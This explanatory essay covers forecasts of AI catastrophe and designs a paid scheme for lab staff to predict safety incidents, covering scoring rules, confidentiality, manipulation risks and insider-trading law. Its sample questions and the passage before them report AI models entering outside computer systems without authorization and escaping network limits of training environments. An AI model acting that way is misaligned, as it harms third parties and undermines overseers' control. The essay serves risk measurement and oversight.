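The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to use financial incentives for forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then tried to persuade one another in mixed teams. The institute paid for accuracy on questions that would soon have an answer and used reciprocal scoring for distant ones. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

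| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' 3% is close to the 5% that published researchers gave without any reward for accuracy, although the questions were not identical. The superforecasters' figure for extinction was about an eighth of the experts', and months of argument with prizes at stake barely narrowed the gap. The experts may have known more, or people who already feared AI may have been more likely to become experts on its dangers. Nobody could earn money for being right about 2100, so we can't tell from the payments which explanation is correct.

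In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. Four questions were about AI's results on three standard tests and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

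The four results don't establish that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. All four results had a common cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Being right about the speed of progress also doesn't make someone right about its consequences. The institute found no clear link between individuals' short-term accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so a buyer of forecasts couldn't use the near-term scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

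The superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a newer panel that predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

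For the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at about 20%, and the sceptics' at 0.12%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong and what counts as a catastrophe, which can't be seen from a single probability of "doom".

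### Whether the numbers carry any information

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, but there is no set of similar worlds in which to count extinctions caused by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third justification is a forecaster's personal judgement, which can deserve trust if she has a good record. They argue that a record built on elections and wars is little evidence of how well she can forecast an event that is both unprecedented and possibly very rare.

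The forecasts would be hard to check. If AI causes no extinction by 2100, that result would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by less than 1.03 to 1. If 100 independent worlds like this one all avoided such an extinction, the result would favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1, because its probability would be 68% if their forecast were right and just under 5% if the experts' forecast were right.

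The most direct reply is that decisions about AI depend on such guesses whether or not anyone writes them down. AI Impacts argues that a government that speeds up a technology is also betting on its consequences, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. It adds that its surveys disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. This second argument holds even if every estimate is wrong, as long as researchers reported their views honestly. AI Impacts describes the figures as rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts.

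If experts have no basis for saying 3%, the same objection applies to sceptics who say 0.1%. A policy that treats the risk as negligible relies on a number as much as one that treats it as urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments should then choose measures that make sense over a wide range of probabilities. An incident-reporting rule might be justified at either figure. A ban on developing stronger models might be justified at 3% but not at 0.1%, and the surveys are least useful for that kind of choice.

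Their argument is much weaker for more frequent events. Observing ten laboratories for ten years gives 100 laboratory-years. If people forecast the chance of a serious incident at each laboratory every year, the results would soon show whether those who said 20% knew more than those who said 5%. Because incidents would have common causes, the 100 laboratory-years would be less informative than 100 independent cases, but they would still provide a record for checking forecasts, which a survey about extinction cannot.

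## Designing a paid elicitation of AI incident probabilities from laboratory staff

A board can pay staff for accurate forecasts of next year's incidents because it will soon learn what happened. It could combine methods that worked in other settings, though the combination would be untested. In the closest precedents, Anthropic polled its staff about its models but did not pay for accuracy, and Google rewarded employees for forecasting company goals rather than safety incidents. It is unclear whether any AI laboratory has run a full scheme of this kind, since one could do so without telling outsiders.

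Suppose the researcher's firm invites 100 employees to forecast four events in 2027. The scheme could run as follows.

1. Before January, the board writes each question, with a deadline and a list of what counts. Two people separately apply the wording to last year's cases, and the board rewrites any question on which they disagree.
2. The board appoints an outside adjudicator, such as a security auditor with no shares in the firm. The adjudicator can read incident logs and interview staff, and earns the same fee whatever the rulings.
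3. The board deposits $200 per employee with an outside administrator, who runs the survey.
4. In the first week of January, each employee reads a one-page summary of last year's confirmed incidents, then gives four probabilities. Bloom and colleagues' business owners forecast better after a similar look at their own records.
5. The administrator tells the board the median and spread of the answers to each question, but no individual's answer.
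6. The adjudicator rules on 31 March 2028, three months after the deadline. The administrator pays all the winners on 15 April, whether or not there was an incident.
7. Each employee privately learns how her forecasts compared with the outcomes, and everyone sees the group's results.

The administrator draws one of the four questions at random for each person and pays on that one, using a matching bet on a year without the event. An employee who reports a probability of r wins the $200 with probability r − r²/2 if the event happens and 1 − r²/2 if it doesn't. If the researcher honestly reports 20%, she has an 82% chance of winning overall, worth $164 on average. The prizes total at most $20,000.

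If she reports 5% instead, her expected loss is 56 cents before the administrator draws a question, and $2.25 if it draws that one. This is far too little to offset a manager's influence. The scheme therefore relies on confidentiality to guard against it, and the money mainly gives her a reason to answer carefully. The survey should tell employees that honesty gives them the best chance of winning and put the formula behind a link, because seeing payoff figures made the Pittsburgh students less truthful.

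### Questions that an outsider can settle

"Will the firm have a serious AI incident in 2027?" is a bad question because employees can interpret "serious AI incident" differently. An employee who counts every blocked attempt might answer 90%, and one who counts only injuries might answer 1%, even if they expect exactly the same events. The board would wrongly conclude that they disagree about the danger, and the adjudicator would have to choose a definition after the fact.

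In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models had gained access to outside computer systems without authorization, and some developers paused training over safety concerns. The table gives four questions based on incidents like these.

| Between 1 January and 31 December 2027: | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Will one of the firm's models enter another organisation's computer system without permission? | Reading private data, changing files or running code there during training, testing or internal use | Public web pages, simulated targets, attacks directed by customers |
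| Will a model get round the network limits of a training or test environment? | Any exchange of data with an outside address that the written plan did not allow | Attempts that the firm's filters blocked, connections that the plan allowed by mistake |
| Will the firm halt a training run for at least seven days in a row over safety or security? | A run on more than 1,000 AI chips, with a written reason dated within two days of the halt | Hardware faults, planned breaks, halts to save money |
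| Will the firm postpone a model's release by at least 30 days because of a safety test? | A delay from a date that the board had approved in writing | Delays over product quality, models with no approved date |

The exclusions prevent arguments over how to resolve the questions. Suppose an engineer accidentally gives a test model full internet access, and the model breaks into another company's server. The first question resolves "yes", but the second resolves "no" because the model did not get around any limits. Without the exclusion, one employee could call the case an escape and another a configuration error.

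Public betting sites also face the difficulty of defining an event. On 10 October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). On its own, the phrase "pausing AI training" could mean stopping one run for a day or every run for weeks, so an investor would need to read the contract's definition before drawing any conclusion from the 40%.

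Even if a question is worded perfectly, the adjudicator can't count an incident that nobody finds. Suppose the researcher believes there is a 20% chance that a model will enter an outside system, but expects the firm to discover only 60% of such cases before the adjudicator rules. Her payment depends on whether a break-in is discovered, which has a 12% chance, so she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 12%. The board would then underestimate the danger, and if the firm's monitoring were worse, the reported number would be even lower.

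The three months between the deadline and the ruling leave time for late discoveries. The board can also ask staff what share of break-ins the firm would discover in time. If they put the chance of a break-in being discovered in time at 12% and that share at 60%, the implied chance of a break-in is 12% ÷ 60% = 20%. To check the 60%, the board could hire testers to stage break-ins and count how many the firm's monitoring catches. If an old incident comes to light after the payments, the administrator should let the winners keep their money but correct the record of the forecasts' accuracy.

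### Who can connect a name to a number

The researcher's manager can punish her for a high estimate only if he learns that she gave it. The firm can handle names in three ways.

| | Named reports | Pseudonyms held by a third party | Fully anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can link a name to a report | The firm | The administrator | Nobody |
| Career stakes | Managers can reward or punish the number | Managers can't see the number, if the administrator keeps its promise | Managers can't see the number, and staff need not rely on a promise |
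| Scoring and feedback | A full record for each person | A full record for each person, kept outside the firm | Group results only |
| Payment | Through payroll | Through the administrator | Single-use codes, or gifts to charity |

None of these arrangements removes the researcher's stake in her shares or in the board's decision, although her answer has less influence when the board sees only the median of 100 answers. Confidentiality also removes the credit she could earn for a correct warning.

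Pseudonyms suit this scheme best because they let the administrator follow each person for several years, which it must do to measure their calibration. Full anonymity is better where staff distrust anyone their employer hires. The administrator could then put single-use codes in identical envelopes and let each employee pick one, so that nobody answers twice, but it couldn't link a person's answers from one year to the next.

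A cash payment can reveal the probability an employee reported. Under the ordinary quadratic rule with a $100 stake, an employee who reported 20% receives $96 after a year without an incident, and a payroll clerk who knows the formula can work out the report from that figure. A prize reveals much less, because every winner receives the same $200. After a year without an incident, someone who reported 20% wins 98% of the time and someone who reported 50% wins 88% of the time, so a win barely distinguishes them.

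Averages can also reveal one person's answer. If the answers of ten team members average 6%, and the average rises to 7.3% when the researcher adds hers, her colleagues can calculate that she answered about 20%. The administrator should therefore report medians rather than averages, only for large groups and only once per round.

A manager could also ask an employee to show him her answer. If she can change it until the survey closes, a screenshot proves little. The administrator shouldn't send her a permanent receipt or a list of her old answers, because the manager could ask to see those too. Feedback should be an overall score instead.

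### Cash, prize chances or charity

Paying the researcher in chances to win a prize, rather than in cash, also removes the ordinary effect of risk aversion. But she can still use either form of payment as insurance for her shares.

A gift to charity could largely solve that problem. Suppose the $200 goes to a malaria charity that she chose before answering. An incident at her firm may ruin her, but it hardly changes what the charity can do with the money, so she has little reason to exaggerate. An AI safety charity would be a poor choice, because she may think its work more urgent after an incident. Giving to charity also makes anonymous payment easier, because the administrator can send each charity a single sum without knowing who won.

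The drawback is that paying a charity gives her a weaker incentive. If she values a dollar for the charity as much as 30 cents for herself, the $2.25 penalty for reporting 5% feels like losing 68 cents. Nearly everyone wants $200, but people differ in how much they care about charity.

The choice of payment depends on how much of the company staff own. A chance to win a personal prize is enough at a laboratory where few employees have valuable shares. Where shares make up most of their wealth, a prize paid to charity is probably better, because the payment no longer has to offset a manager's displeasure. The board could test whether employees use the personal prize as insurance by randomly assigning half the staff to each form of payment. If they do, those who can win the prize for themselves should report higher probabilities than those who can win it for a charity.

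### Staff who could cause, hide or relabel an incident

Laboratory staff can influence whether an incident happens as well as predict it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that an in-house market on whether a product will launch successfully may encourage sabotage. They study *principal-aligned* payment schemes, which never reward participants for acting against the interests of the organisation running the scheme.

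An internal market on incidents would not be aligned, because any trader who raises the price becomes better off if there is an incident, even a trader who thinks one unlikely. Suppose the market used the quadratic rule with a $100 stake, and the researcher moved the price from 5% to the 20% she believes. She would gain $26.25 if an incident happened and lose $3.75 if it didn't.

If the firm instead scored each person separately under the ordinary quadratic rule, the researcher's honest report would pay her $60 less if an incident happened than if none did. But the rule pays most for a forecast that is certain and right, and the easiest way for her to make one is to control the event. She could report 100% and make sure an incident happened, or report 0% and conceal any incident. Either would pay her $100, instead of the $84 she expects from an honest report.

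The matching bet on a quiet year removes the incentive to cause an incident. If she reports 100% and then causes one, she has a 50% chance of winning the $200, which is worth $100 on average, compared with $164 for reporting honestly. Whatever number she reports, her chance of winning is at least as high after a quiet year as after an incident.

This protection is expensive with many participants. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an aligned scheme with n participants must pay on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned. In a market that uses a scoring rule, each forecaster pays what the organiser owes the previous one, so, as Boutilier notes, the organiser pays only for the final forecast, however many people trade. But an aligned scheme has to give every person who could cause the incident a financial reason not to. The board can afford that for 100 employees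 with a $200 prize, but the same protection would cost more in a scheme open to the public.

Job incentives also help keep reports honest. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees, Alice and Bob, who decide each week whether to work hard on a project while also betting on whether it will succeed. When hard work has a cost or reward apart from the bets, within a certain range, the market doesn't change how hard they work, and they report honestly. Without that cost or reward, betting can distort both their effort and their reports.

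This result favours small prizes. An engineer who would lose her job for arranging a break-in is unlikely to do it for $200. But the model has only two employees and assumes that their effort benefits or harms them immediately. At a real laboratory, the danger is greatest for acts that have little downside for the employee and are easy to deny. For example, an engineer might leave a faulty network filter unrepaired for another week without anyone noticing.

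Hiding an incident is one of those acts, and the matching bet makes it slightly more attractive. An employee who reports 0% and keeps an incident out of the record is certain to win $200, which is $36 more than the researcher expects from reporting honestly. The employee already has a much larger motive if she owns shares. If she holds $200,000 of them and news of an incident would cut the price by 30%, hiding it saves her $60,000. The prize adds little to that motive, but one hidden incident would still make the honest forecasters look wrong.

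Relabelling is easier still. If a question asks about "severity 1" incidents, the employee who assigns the labels can decide the outcome by choosing "severity 2". The sample questions avoid this by describing what must happen, without using the firm's categories. The adjudicator should also read a random sample of closed cases, though this is a weak check by itself. If one of 200 closed cases is a concealed incident, an adjudicator who reads 40 has only a one in five chance of finding it. Employees therefore need a confidential way to send the adjudicator evidence until the day of the ruling, and anyone who conceals an incident should lose the prize.

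People who classify incidents or decide on pauses shouldn't be able to win a prize on those questions. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models people who bet on an outcome and then help to decide it. An executive who answers the third sample question could do the same by reporting 0% and then voting against a pause that the firm needs. He could still give an unpaid forecast. Polymarket adopted a similar rule in March 2026, barring people with authority or influence over an event from betting on it (CBS News, *Polymarket buckles down on insider trading after scrutiny over suspiciously timed bets*).

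A forecast can also change the event without any misconduct. Suppose the board will add new controls if the researcher reports more than 30%, and she expects them to reduce the risk from 20% to 5%. Reporting just over 30% raises her expected winnings on that question from $164 to about $184, because the controls make an incident less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that ordinary proper scoring rules can reward such manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids it. A simpler defence is for the board to use the median forecast, which one person among 100 can rarely move far. But if many employees reason the same way, the board will pay for controls it wouldn't have chosen if it had been told the risk was 20%.

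### Why an internal scheme differs from open betting

Laboratory staff can already find bets on their employers outside work. An employee who knew Anthropic's plans for October 2026 could have profited from the Polymarket contract on a training pause, at the expense of traders who didn't know those plans.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over prediction-market activity. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told staff that the person had used confidential company information in connection with outside markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED's report. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. OpenAI had updated its policy to explicitly ban such bets before the dismissal, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026).

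Few other employers had explicit rules when Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds that March. Banks have since introduced rules quickly. In July, Reuters' *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say* described a Goldman Sachs ban on bets about financial markets and politics that could create a conflict of interest, though the bank still allowed bets on sports and entertainment. Bank of America restricted contracts about the bank itself, the economy and financial services. Haque's *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (2026) reports that by November, at least half of the American banks considered important to the whole financial system limited their staff's personal bets. The same month, AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported restrictions on Apple's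 employees and contractors.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets. It treats event contracts as swaps, a type of financial contract, and applies its anti-fraud Rule 180.1 to them. To prove insider trading under this rule, the CFTC has to show that the trader misused confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer, according to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*.

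The CFTC had brought four such cases by October 2026, including one for manipulation. In the case closest to a laboratory's situation, a Google engineer allegedly earned more than $1 million by betting on the company's list of most-searched people before it was published. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the engineer in May. George Santos, a former congressman, allegedly bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. His plans were his own information, so the CFTC accused him of manipulation instead, alleging that he had made misleading statements about them. An employee who bet on an incident and then concealed it could face a similar accusation.

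Some of the law remains unsettled. The Google engineer's lawyers argue that the trading took place outside the United States. Defendants may also dispute whether a bet on internet searches is a swap, since a swap generally has to concern an event with possible economic consequences. The second defence would probably be weaker for a bet on a training pause, which could affect chip sales and the value of AI companies. Trading sites can also forbid conduct that the law allows, as Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) notes. The CFTC is still changing its rules. It sent a final rule on its oversight of prediction markets to the White House in November (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*), and on 3 December it proposed new standards for the markets' advertising and incentive programmes (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction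 Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*).

The board's scheme differs from these bets because the firm itself invites employees to use its confidential information, so an employee who answers the survey doesn't breach a duty to her employer. She risks no money of her own, takes none from a stranger, and can win at most $200. Her answer doesn't move a public price that could reveal confidential information to outsiders. Lawyers would still need to check the scheme against the rules on lotteries, employee pay and financial contracts.

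The results could become inside information. If the median estimate of the probability of a break-in rises from 5% to 40%, a director who sells shares before investors learn why may break insider trading law. The board should limit who sees the results and bar them from trading while the results are secret. It must also forbid staff to bet on the same events elsewhere, because a $10,000 position on a public site would give an employee a much stronger reason to misreport her estimate than a $200 prize gives her to be honest.

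### How little fifty events can show

At the end of the year, the firm will have 400 forecasts from 100 employees but only four outcomes. All 100 forecasts of a break-in, for example, will be checked against the same outcome. Recruiting another 100 employees would make the median forecast steadier but would not add any outcomes to check it against.

Suppose several laboratories pool their results and collect 50 independent events, each of which staff gave a 10% chance. If the staff are calibrated, the expected number of events that happen is 50 × 0.1 = 5. The standard deviation, or usual spread around that number, is √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), about 2.1. If the true rate were 20%, the expected number would be 10 and the standard deviation about 2.8, so the ranges within two standard deviations of 5 and 10 overlap.

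| Events that happen | Probability if the true rate is 10% | Probability if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 62% | 5% |
| 6 to 9 | 36% | 40% |
| 10 or more | 2% | 56% |

A board that took ten or more events occurring as evidence of understatement would rarely accuse calibrated staff. But if the true rate were 20%, twice what staff had said, the board would miss the understatement 44% of the time, and if it were 15%, 79% of the time. To detect a true rate of 20% about nine times in ten, while accusing calibrated staff about as rarely, it would need forecasts on around 130 independent events.

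Incidents with a common cause weaken the test further. Suppose all 50 events depend partly on one piece of security software that several laboratories use. In one year out of ten, the software has a serious flaw, and each event has a 37% chance of happening. In the other nine years, each has a 7% chance. The average is still 10%, so staff who don't know which kind of year is coming are right to say 10%.

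In a bad year about 18 of the 50 events will happen, and in a good year three or four. The standard deviation of the count rises from 2.1 to about 4.9. If staff are calibrated, the chance of ten or more events rises from 2% to about 10%, and in most other years they will look slightly too pessimistic. With this larger spread, the 50 events carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

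The adjudicator can record the cause of each incident so that analysts don't mistake 18 consequences of one flaw for 18 separate failures. The board can also collect forecasts over several years and ask staff for the probability of a shared flaw. In the meantime, it can compare forecasts made within the same year. If one flaw affects every laboratory, that year's results provide little evidence about whether 10% was the right average, but they still show whether staff gave higher probabilities to the systems that failed than to the others.
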